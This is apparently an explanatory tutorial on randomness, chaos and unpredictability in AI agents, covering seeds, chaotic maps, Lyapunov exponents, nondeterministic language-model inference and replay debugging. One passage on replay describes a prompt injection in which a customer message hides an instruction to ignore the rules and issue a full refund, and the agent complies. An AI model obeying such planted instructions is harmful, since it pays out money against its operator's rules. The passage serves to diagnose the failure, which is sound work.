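# Randomness, chaos and the predictability of AI agents: when random choice makes behaviour unsafe

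## What randomness and chaos mean for an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that observes a situation, takes an action, observes the result and acts again, usually many times. Robots, game-playing programs and assistants built on language models all work this way. Many of them choose their actions partly at random, so the same request can produce different responses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why such systems vary, note that this troubles managers and product owners in particular. The worry is that nobody can vouch for the safety of a machine whose actions can't be predicted.

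That argument conflates four sources of variation. Some agents randomise because their designers want them to. Language models add sampling noise, because the software picks each piece of text at random from a list of candidates. Two runs can also differ through numerical variation, when a computer rounds the same sum in two slightly different ways. Finally, a system with no random element can be chaotic, meaning that it reacts so strongly to tiny differences that nobody can forecast it for long. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, complain that researchers who train agents by trial and error often treat chaos as just more randomness. The confusion matters in practice because a measure that removes one source of variation may do nothing about another.

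### Policies, trajectories and entropy

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on learning from reward, a deterministic policy maps each situation s to a single action, a = π(s). A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability, π(a | s), and the agent draws an action according to those probabilities. A delivery robot that always turns left at a certain junction follows a deterministic policy there. If it turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, its policy is stochastic, and even someone who knows the policy exactly cannot be sure which way the robot will turn this time.

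Each action changes the situation, and the agent then chooses another action in the new situation. One complete run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and onwards, is a trajectory. Agent and environment form a closed loop, since each responds to the other. In an agent built on a language model, the loop has an extra stage, in which the model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and the surrounding software then reads the text as an action. Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent that can look up an account, issue a refund or pass the case to a human. Given the same complaint, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run and pass the case on immediately in another.

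Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. A deterministic choice has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1, and a choice among four equally likely actions has 2. If an agent takes a rare action with probability 0.01 and its usual action otherwise, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The formula uses only probabilities, so the entropy is the same whether the rare action is greeting a customer twice or opening a chlorine valve. Low entropy is therefore a poor indicator of safety.

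Bista mentions two ordinary reasons to want some entropy. An agent that never varies its actions may never discover better ones, and an opponent in a game can exploit a player whose moves are predictable. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) judged it "probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine" because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. A systematic search may have to go through a huge block of useless candidates before it reaches a good one, and a random search avoids this problem.

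### A random choice is a rule with a hidden input

Inside a computer, a stochastic policy is a fixed rule that takes one more input than a deterministic one. Write it as

a = f(s, e),

where s is the situation and e stands for some random bits. To build f for the delivery robot, lay its actions along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability: left runs from 0 to 0.7, right from 0.7 to 1. Now draw e uniformly from that line and take whichever action it lands on. If e is 0.62 the robot turns left, and if e is 0.81 it turns right. All the randomness has moved into e, and f itself is as mechanical as multiplication. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Retriever*, a software framework for robots, apply the same rewriting to policies trained by reward and to vision-language models that sample their output.

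The random bits usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which uses arithmetic to turn a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that look patternless. *The Middle of the Square* (Hayes, 2022) describes the earliest one for digital computers, von Neumann's middle-square method. It squares a four-digit seed, takes the middle four digits of the result as the next number, and repeats. If the seed is 1234, the square is 01522756 and the next number is 5227. Squaring 5227 gives 27321529, so the number after that is 3215, followed by 3362. Anyone who starts from 1234 gets the same sequence.

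Von Neumann (1961), in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, first printed in 1951, joked that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". Yet he rejected feeding a machine directly from a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay. His only stated reason was that checking a suspect calculation means repeating it, and fresh random numbers would make the repeat a different calculation. Engineers who debug agents today want seeds for the same reason.

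Whether a sampled action is predictable depends on what the observer knows. If a policy chooses by fair coin toss, an onlooker without the seed faces one bit of uncertainty per decision. Someone who holds the seed and the agent's inputs faces none, because they can run the generator ahead and read off every choice before the agent makes it. The seed's length also limits the onlooker's total uncertainty, however long the agent runs. A 64-bit seed can start at most 2⁶⁴ different streams, so ten thousand coin-toss decisions drawn from one such seed contain at most 64 bits of real uncertainty. Hydari and Iqbal compare the situation to a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by repeated random trials. Analysts describe the simulation in terms of probability, but a run with a given seed will repeat exactly if they also control the program and its numerical environment.

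The last condition matters because a seed fixes only the agent's own random draws. It cannot stop a web page from changing between two runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that a replay of their robot software will produce the same sequence of outputs if one keeps the code, the initial state, the seeds or recorded random outputs, every outside input the agent consumed, and a log of when each component ran and delivered its result. The guarantee covers the order and content of events, but not bit-identical arithmetic on graphics processors.

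### Chaos without any random draw

The standard example of chaos is a single line of algebra. Let x be this year's population of some insect, as a fraction of the largest possible, and let next year's be

x → a·x(1 − x).

The number *a* sets how fast the population grows when it is small. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, traced what happens as *a* increases. Between 1 and 3, the population settles at a constant value. Above 3, it alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight. Past about 3.57, from some starting points, it stays within its limits but never repeats. Li and Yorke, the mathematicians whose work May was reviewing, had called such behaviour "chaotic".

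Set a to 4, the map used from here on, and start two copies at 0.2000 and 0.2001.

| Step | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.74 |

After thirteen steps one population has nearly died out and the other stands at three quarters of its maximum. Nothing random happened to either.

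The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on this separation. If two trajectories start a tiny distance δ₀ apart and are a distance δₜ apart after t steps, then the distance grows roughly as δₜ ≈ δ₀·e^(λt), and the exponent is

λ = lim (1/t) · ln(δₜ / δ₀),

where one first lets δ₀ shrink towards zero and then lets t grow without limit. Taking the limits in that order keeps the two trajectories close enough for the growth to be measurable, since in a bounded system they cannot separate for ever. A positive λ means that small differences grow, a negative one that they die away. For a map of one variable the exponent is also the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope, and for x → 4x(1 − x) it comes to exactly ln 2, about 0.69. On average, errors double at every step.

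Chaos makes prediction fail because small differences grow exponentially while the trajectories stay within limits. The trajectories keep folding back over the same range, so a difference in the tenth decimal place eventually determines whether x is large or small. Compound interest also magnifies small initial differences exponentially, but a savings account is easy to forecast because its balance keeps growing instead of folding back.

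The Lyapunov exponent is a property of the closed loop formed by an agent and its environment, so the agent can change it. Suppose a fish stock x follows the chaotic equation x → 4x(1 − x), and a manager removes 37.5 per cent of the stock each year. The equation for what remains is x → 2.5x(1 − x). The stock now settles at 0.6, and near that value an error halves at every step, so the exponent is −ln 2. A simple deterministic policy has made a chaotic system stable without changing the biology of the fish. A bad policy could do the reverse, and studying the agent in isolation would reveal neither effect. We would need measurements to tell whether a particular trained robot or language model is in a loop of this kind.

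In an early physical example, Turing wrote that the displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He added that digital computers avoid this problem because they jump between clearly separate states, so reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it later. This holds for a program whose state someone can copy exactly. It is less true of an agent that reads a camera or whose arithmetic rounds differently between runs, because the state is then only nearly the same each time. Digital computers also can't be chaotic in the strict sense. One that iterates x → 4x(1 − x) can represent only finitely many values of x, so it must eventually repeat itself, whereas the ideal map need not. In practice, people measure how errors grow over runs that end well before any repetition.

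### What better information buys

How far ahead can one forecast a chaotic system? If the exponent is λ, the initial error δ₀ and the largest tolerable error Δ, the horizon is about

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ / δ₀).

For the map with a = 4, if δ₀ is 10⁻¹⁰ and Δ is 1, the full range of x, the horizon is ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2, or about 33 steps. Von Neumann reached the same figure when he considered using the map, which his colleague Ulam had suggested, as a source of random digits. He observed that after that many steps one is testing only the machine's round-off errors.

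His derivation also shows why. Substituting x = sin²(πα) turns the map into α → 2α, with any whole number dropped. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left, so each step discards the leading digit of α. Knowing the starting value to ten decimal places means knowing about 33 binary digits, and the system uses up one per step.

If the observer's instrument becomes a thousand times as accurate, the horizon grows by only ln(1000)/ln 2, or about 10 steps. Another thousandfold improvement adds about 10 more. A more intelligent monitor watching a chaotic system would face the same limit. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as an example. If the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, neither a human nor an arbitrarily capable machine can plan the next shot.

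An agent can also randomise by design, for example by taking a certain rare action with probability 0.01 at each decision. Without the seed, no observer can predict when it will take that action. Guessing "not this time" is right 99 times in 100, but it misses every occurrence of the action. A better camera would not help either, since the situation s contains no information about the next draw. Yet the total over 10,000 independent decisions is easy to forecast. Its average is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Over a million decisions, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the typical relative error falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

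These figures depend heavily on the decisions being independent. Suppose the software makes one draw for each block of 100 consecutive decisions. The average number of rare actions in 10,000 decisions is still 100, but there are only 100 draws. The spread rises from 10 to about 100, and the chance of seeing no rare action at all is 37 per cent. An evaluator who saw no rare actions in 10,000 decisions and assumed independence would badly underestimate how often the agent takes them.

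### How each can pass for the other

Suppose an observer of the chaotic map cannot see x, only a lamp that lights when x exceeds one half. Starting from 0.2, the lamp is off, on, on, off, on, on, on, off, off, on. For almost every starting value, the lamp is on half of the time in the long run, past readings don't help predict the next one, and every pattern of n readings occurs with frequency 1/2ⁿ. The readings therefore have the same statistics as fair coin flips, with one new bit of information per step. This rate equals the map's Lyapunov exponent, which is ln 2 in natural logarithms, or one bit. Some starting values are exceptions, such as exactly 0.75, where the map stays at 0.75 and the lamp stays on, but a randomly chosen start has probability zero of being an exception.

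Other systems show the same resemblance. Werndl (2009) proved in *Are deterministic descriptions and indeterministic descriptions observationally equivalent?* that many deterministic systems give the same predictions as some random process, and that every random process gives the same predictions as some deterministic system. Feigenbaum, in *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, describes a number generator that only shifts the decimal point along a fraction with a very long repeating block. Anyone who knows the fraction can predict the output entirely, yet it passes the statistical tests for randomness. Turing had already observed in 1950 that watching a machine from outside does not normally show whether it has a random element, because it might be basing its choices on the digits of π.

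You often can't tell from an agent's output alone which kind of unpredictability it has. The kinds differ in where the uncertainty comes from, and therefore in what would reduce it. For the lamp, it comes from the unmeasured digits of the starting value x, and each thousandfold improvement in the precision of x lets us predict ten more steps. For an agent with a pseudo-random generator, it comes from the seed, an initial condition that can be recorded exactly, unlike the position of a robot's arm. Obtaining the seed removes the agent's part of the uncertainty entirely. If the bits come from a physical source such as radioactive decay, no available measurement helps, and we can only record the draws after they happen.

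Randomness and chaos can also combine. A single random draw early in a run can put an agent into a slightly different situation, and a chaotic loop will then magnify the difference. Rudd-Jones and colleagues open their paper with a thought experiment in which two states differ by the smallest amount a computer can represent. Both receive identical actions, yet one run reaches its goal and the other fails. Removing the random draws from such an agent would leave most of its unpredictability in place.

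### Four questions about prediction

Whether an agent is predictable depends on what one wants to predict. This could be its next action, its whole trajectory, how often it takes each action over many runs, or whether it causes harm. The same agent can be predictable in some of these respects but not in others.

The chaotic map shows that the first three do not always occur together. Its next value is easy to compute, with an error perhaps twice that of the measurement. Its trajectory cannot be predicted beyond a few dozen steps. But its long-run frequencies are easy to predict. Almost regardless of where it started, x spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1 and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55.

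Randomised agents are also harder to predict over a long sequence of actions than for a single action, but for a simpler reason. If an observer has a 99 per cent chance of guessing each action correctly, and the draws are independent, the chance of guessing 100 actions in a row is 37 per cent. For 1,000 actions it is about one in 23,000. The number of possible outputs makes language models harder still to predict. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens. Predicting the exact wording of a long answer is therefore unrealistic, but it is seldom necessary.

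An evaluator can most often hope to know the frequencies of an agent's actions, but these hold only while conditions stay the same. The rare-action agent takes its rare action 1 per cent of the time in situations where its policy assigns it that probability. With different users or in a different building, the mix of situations changes, and the overall rate may change too. AI Impacts cautions that a chaotic system's statistics may also drift, or that the system may have several long-run patterns of behaviour and settle into any one of them. A stable average in last month's records is evidence about next month only if there is reason to think neither has happened.

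Whether an agent causes harm depends on which trajectories are harmful and how probable they are, not on how many trajectories are possible. A courier robot that visits ten safe addresses in random order has 3,628,800 possible routes, or nearly 22 bits of entropy. Tomorrow's route is almost impossible to guess, but this doesn't matter because every route ends with all ten parcels delivered. Similarly, a pinball bounces chaotically but stays under the glass. A robot with no random element that turns left at every junction, including the one at the top of a staircase, is perfectly predictable, but it will fall down the stairs every time it gets there.

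Predictable failure also occurs in trained systems. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) compares two controllers for a small four-rotor aircraft, one trained with a deterministic policy and the other with a stochastic policy. From a moderate starting position, (−1.5, 1.5, 1.5), they flew almost identically. From the most extreme position in their training range, (−2.5, 2.5, 2.5), the deterministic controller crashed and the stochastically trained one reached its target. This shows that a deterministic policy can be the one that crashes, but it doesn't prove that randomness in flight makes aircraft safer, because the evidence is a handful of plotted flights and the paper attributes the difference to better exploration during training.

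Repeatability can conceal danger. Suppose a language model refuses a hazardous request with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will typically produce the refusal on every attempt, so a thousand tests may show no harmful answers. Users whose software samples from the same model would see about twenty harmful answers per thousand requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which is about sampling rather than mathematical chaos, calls such clean test results "deterministic illusions" of robustness. If the harmful answer were the most probable one, greedy decoding would produce it every time, and the agent would be fully predictable but unsafe.

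Harm can be predictable even when individual actions are not. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 probability of deleting a customer's records at each decision. After 1,000 independent decisions, the chance that it has deleted nothing is about 0.00004. The operator can't predict when a deletion will happen or which customer it will affect, but at least one is almost certain. An operator who waits to intervene until the next action is predictable will therefore act too late.

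## Finding out why two runs differ

A customer disputes an order and asks for a refund. In one run the support agent looks up the order, and in the next, given the same message, it passes the case to a human. Sampling noise is an obvious possible cause, but Hydari and Iqbal distinguish several layers at which two runs can diverge, and a fix at one layer usually doesn't affect the others.

### Start from the first difference

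An investigator needs a log of every step in both runs: the full text that the software sent to the model (the context), the model's raw output, the action the software read from that output, the tool's reply, and any retry or blocked action. The investigator then looks for the first entry that differs between the two logs, because that difference may have caused all the later ones.

| First entry that differs | Where the variation entered | What to freeze or replay | What a fixed seed does |
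|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, same context | Token sampling | Model, context, decoding settings, generator state | Repeats the random draws |
| Model output, same context | Numerical variation in the serving system | Batching, numerical routines, precision, hardware, model version | Nothing about rounding |
| Context | Memory, retrieved documents, prompt assembly, list of tools | The finished context | Nothing |
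| Action, same model output | Parser, validation rules, retries, timeouts | Software version, rules, timing | Nothing |
| Tool reply, same action | Databases, web pages, clocks, people | Snapshots or recorded replies | Nothing |

Sampling and numerical variation can both make outputs differ, so telling them apart takes a further test. The investigator sends the saved context to the model many times with greedy decoding, which makes no random draw. If the outputs still differ, sampling cannot be the reason. Running the same model on a private machine, one request at a time, then shows whether the variation came from sharing a server. If greedy decoding gives the same output a hundred times, rounding has not changed the top choice for this context, but it may do so for another.

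The same search works for a robot, whose context consists of camera images and other sensor readings. The log must also record when each component ran, which is one of Zhao and colleagues' conditions for replay.

### How one token becomes a different action

Hydari and Iqbal work through the moment at which the refund agent chooses a tool. The model gives each candidate token a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

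pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Their toy example has four candidates.

| Candidate | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Share of the line at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

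The software draws a number between 0 and 1, as the delivery robot did. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.60 selects lookup_order and a draw of 0.70 selects escalate_case. At temperature 0.5, both draws would select lookup_order.

In a real model, a tool's name usually takes several tokens, and the runs diverge at the first token that differs. In the first run, the model asks the database for order A173. In the second, it calls for a human and gives "refund dispute" as the reason. The order's details then enter the first run's context, while the second run's context shows only that the case is in a queue. From then on, the two runs have different token probabilities, even if their random draws are identical. In a chatbot, the same one-token difference might have changed only the wording of a sentence.

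With a fixed seed, the whole output repeats as long as the model, context and computed probabilities also match. But the seed fixes only the order of the random numbers, not which decision uses each one. If all model calls share a generator and a timeout causes an extra call in the second run, that call uses some of the numbers, so every later decision gets a different number than it did in the first run.

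Shared servers have a related problem, because the usual sampling routine can give different results when the server processes several requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a solution for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Its sampling routine computes a separate random number for each candidate token from the request's own seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. When the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability that the formula gives. The same inputs and seed then always yield the same token, even at temperatures above zero.

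### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1230 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He used ordinary computer arithmetic to add the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different sums.

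The order in which numbers are added affects rounding, but thread scheduling usually isn't what changes that order between runs. The common explanation is that a graphics processor runs many threads in parallel and adds their results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the order to thread scheduling, and Horace He, writing for Thinking Machines Lab, quotes the passage as an example of the common view. His objection is based on a short experiment in which a graphics processor multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gives the same result every time, down to the last bit. Some operations do add results in the order they arrive, but calculating token scores from a context typically involves none of them.

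He's own explanation is that the rounding depends on how many requests from different users a server processes together, in a batch. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole sum for one request. Doing the same with a small batch would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals. This groups the numbers differently, as when the three-digit machine added the two 4s first, and the rounding changes.

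The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the customer cannot see. An operator who knew every request in the batch could repeat the calculation exactly, but for each customer the other customers' requests are a hidden input. The same thing happens on servers without graphics processors. As a remedy, He proposes batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size.

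To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The 1,000 completions contained 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for He's explanation because the kernels removed all the variation, but the test covered only one model and one prompt.

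The kernels slow the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short completions. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

### Where rounding changes the choice

Queens is part of New York City, so that first split made little difference to the meaning. Yuan and colleagues measured how such splits affect whether answers are correct. They ran four models with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems, under 12 configurations that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They recorded how much accuracy varied and a divergence index, which is the position of the first token at which the answers to a question differ.

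The effect was largest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The set has only 30 problems, so one standard deviation is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Rounding is more likely to change a token somewhere in a long answer, and once a token has changed, the rest of the reasoning may differ too.

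These figures are for BF16, a common 16-bit format with so few digits that it stores 1.00012 as 1. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, the variation disappeared on the competition problems and fell to 0.12 points on the 500 problems. Greater precision makes changed tokens much rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it takes more memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues save some of that memory by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

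Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the top two scores are close. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 per cent to 43.91 per cent in one configuration, but "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent in another. The gap between their scores had moved by about 0.125. The refund agent's top two scores differ by 1.15, about nine times as much, so a disturbance of this size would not change its greedy choice.

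A change in one score could still change a sampled choice. If the score of lookup_order falls by 0.125 while the others stay the same, its share of the line from 0 to 1 shrinks from 0.637 to about 0.61. A draw of 0.62 then selects lookup_order in one run and escalate_case in the other, although both runs used the same seed.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves vary between runs. They ran each test 50 times on four models and four kinds of accelerator, batching the same question with different sets of other questions. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The scores fluctuated by similar amounts at every probability, so the difference comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. A small change δ in one score changes its probability p by about p(1 −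 p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Fu and colleagues suggest that an investigator can search a single run for weak points by looking for tokens where an alternative was about as likely. Their tests used BF16 on single processors, so probabilities may change more or less on other set-ups. For a rare harmful action, the relative change matters too. Raising the action's score by 0.1 increases a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.011, but the action then happens about 10% more often.

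### How far deterministic serving is available

Companies that sell access to their models make only weak promises that a run can be repeated. OpenAI's developer guide, *Advanced usage*, offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who set a seed and keep all other settings the same. Users can check a code called the system fingerprint to see whether OpenAI has changed its configuration. In an older OpenAI tutorial, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), five runs with the same seed, temperature 0 and identical fingerprints produced four different texts.

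Microsoft also warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Cohere tells customers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Anthropic states in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

Some of these controls may be disappearing. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another. Shah (2026) writes in *Causal Agent Replay* that some of the newest models may not accept a temperature setting. Investigators who use such a service have to record its outputs as they occur, because no setting will reliably reproduce them.

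People who run open-weight models themselves have better options. vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a batch-invariant mode, and its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, explains how to switch it on. The developers still label the mode beta and have tested it on many models, including several from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. SGLang also has a deterministic mode. In 50 trials of one test, its ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs and its deterministic mode produced one. The average slowdown was about 34 per cent, and the LMSYS post recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

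A stricter test found mismatches in both programs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the complete lists of token scores bit by bit. Besides the batch size, they varied whether the server read a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. Both choices can change the order of additions. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode did so with one attention routine but not with another. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs showed mismatches in every category. When vLLM read prompts in pieces of different sizes, none of the 90 comparisons matched.

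Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and scores that differ in the last bit often produce the same text, but an investigator should still test the exact model and configuration in use before relying on a setting marked "deterministic". Qin and colleagues also built a server and checked its scheduling and arithmetic with machine-verified proofs. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Their guarantee covers one graphics processor and a fixed configuration, so different hardware may still change the results.

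Much everyday service does without these modes because they slow the server down. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) measured a loss of up to 74 per cent from batch-invariant operations. Its alternative is to keep the shape of the batch fixed, padding it where necessary, so that the server can keep using mostly ordinary, fast kernels.

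### Context, parsing and tools

Perfectly deterministic serving would still leave three layers at which the refund agent's runs could part.

Two runs may have different contexts even when the customer typed the same words. A search may have returned another version of the refund policy, or the agent's memory may contain a note from an earlier conversation. Repeating the search and reloading the memory could introduce the same change again, so the investigator should send the exact text saved from the earlier run. If this restores the old behaviour, the investigator can swap one part of the context at a time between the two runs, first the policy and then the memory, until the action changes.

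An investigator can test parsing without calling the model, by feeding the saved output to the parser again and checking whether it produces the same action. A new validation rule may reject a refund command that last week's software accepted, and a rejected command often triggers a retry, in which the model may choose a different action. Timeouts are harder to reproduce because they depend on how long each step took, so the log has to include timing as well as text.

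Two runs may differ because a tool or the outside world changed between them. The order database may show the parcel as "in transit" in the morning and "delivered" in the afternoon, and the agent may be right to respond differently. To compare the runs fairly, the investigator gives both the same recorded reply or database snapshot. Repeating the real action would be a mistake, since a second call to the refund tool could pay the customer twice.

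### What exact replay gives an investigator

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the result each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. A full replay returns every recorded result instead of calling the model again, so it reproduces the run even if the provider has since changed the model. The investigator can then examine a failure as often as necessary.

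Testing a repair requires a partial replay. In one of the six test incidents, the agent took a refund amount from the order's identification number. The test replays the model's faulty request from the record but runs the refund tool live in a safe environment. It fails with the old tool and passes with the repaired one, which caps the amount. A full replay would give the same result for both tools, because it would return the recorded refund without running either.

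Chawla and Koul also planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools of all six incidents. Their tests caught 51, and none of the faults they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of the faults, since each recording contains only one input. If the recorded refund was 1,730 dollars, a cap mistakenly set at 500 dollars instead of 100 still blocks it, so the test passes. The recordings also leave out anything nobody marked for recording, such as a tool reading the clock. All six agents used simulated models, so the study shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would capture real incidents.

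Replay can also help find the step that caused a failure. In an example from Shah, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had already decided to issue the refund. Shah's method restores the exact state before a step, lets the model choose again, and runs the agent forward many times.

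An agent might issue a refund in 40 per cent of runs when it repeats the decision, but in all of them when it repeats only the tool call. Repeating the lookup also gives 40 per cent, because the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome, which here is the decision. So far the evidence for the method comes mainly from artificial processes with a known cause. The method also depends on restoring the earlier state faithfully. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time replays exactly with a fixed seed, whereas for hosted models the software can only report how often the replayed action matches the original.

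A replay shows that a failure can happen and helps to explain it, but replaying one recorded run, even a thousand times, doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A repeatable output can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would meet their definition of determinism. If the operator of the refund agent holds every layer fixed and the agent still pays the wrong amount, the fault is easier to study, but every customer whose request produces the same context will receive the same wrong refund.

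## Testing whether a controlled machine behaves chaotically

A physical robot can't repeat a run exactly because it never starts in exactly the same state twice. Its arm rests a fraction of a degree from where it rested yesterday, and its sensors have errors too. These small differences matter more if the closed loop magnifies them than if it shrinks them. In a simulator, a tester can measure whether they grow or shrink by running a second copy of the machine from a slightly different starting state.

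### Measuring how fast two copies separate

The usual procedure is Benettin's method. The tester copies the complete state of the simulated machine, displaces the copy by a small distance, say 0.0001, and runs both versions for a few steps under the same policy. The tester records the natural logarithm of the factor by which the gap has grown, moves the copy back towards the original until the gap is 0.0001 again, and repeats. The sum of the logarithms divided by the total number of steps is an estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent.

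These are the first four rounds for the map x → 4x(1 − x), starting from 0.2 and rescaling after every step.

| Step | Original moves to | Gap after the step | Logarithm of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.000240 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.9216 | 0.000112 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.2890 | 0.000337 | 1.216 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.000169 | 0.523 |

The logarithms average 0.68, close to the true exponent of ln 2, about 0.69. Such close agreement after four steps is luck. A fifth step would move the average to 0.73, so testers use long runs.

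Rescaling matters because two copies of this map can never be more than 1 apart. Without it, comparing only the first and last gaps of a 1,000-step run would give at most ln(10,000)/1,000, or about 0.009, making a strongly chaotic system look nearly neutral.

With an AI agent, the copy must include everything that affects the next step, such as the agent's memory. If the policy is stochastic, the original and the copy also need the same random draws. Otherwise they would drift apart even in a loop that shrinks every difference between them.

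A physical machine can't be copied in this way, but a tester can search a long recording for two moments when the machine was in nearly the same state, and measure how quickly its behaviour after one diverges from its behaviour after the other. This takes far more data. In *Predicting fall risk using multiple mechanics-based metrics for a planar biped model*, Williams and Martin (2023) estimated exponents from the recorded motion of a simulated two-legged robot, and they think accurate values may require well over a thousand steps.

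A system has as many exponents as state variables. Together they describe how a small ball of starting states around the original stretches in some directions and shrinks in others as the system runs. The largest exponent is the growth rate of the ball's longest axis, and the sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of its volume. For example, if the exponents are 0.1 and −0.3 per step, ten steps make a small disc 2.7 times as long and a twentieth as wide, so its area falls to about 14 per cent of the original. To measure all the exponents, the tester displaces one copy of the system in each direction and regularly makes the displacements perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth.

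The two numbers give a simple classification.

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: neighbouring runs converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: they separate within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: they separate without limit |

This is only a rule of thumb. The map above has a single exponent, ln 2, so the sum of its exponents is positive, yet x always stays between 0 and 1. A system that multiplies one variable by 1.1 and another by 0.5 at each step has a negative sum, but the first variable grows without limit. A tester should therefore also check directly that the runs stay within limits.

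### Chaotic controllers in simulated robots

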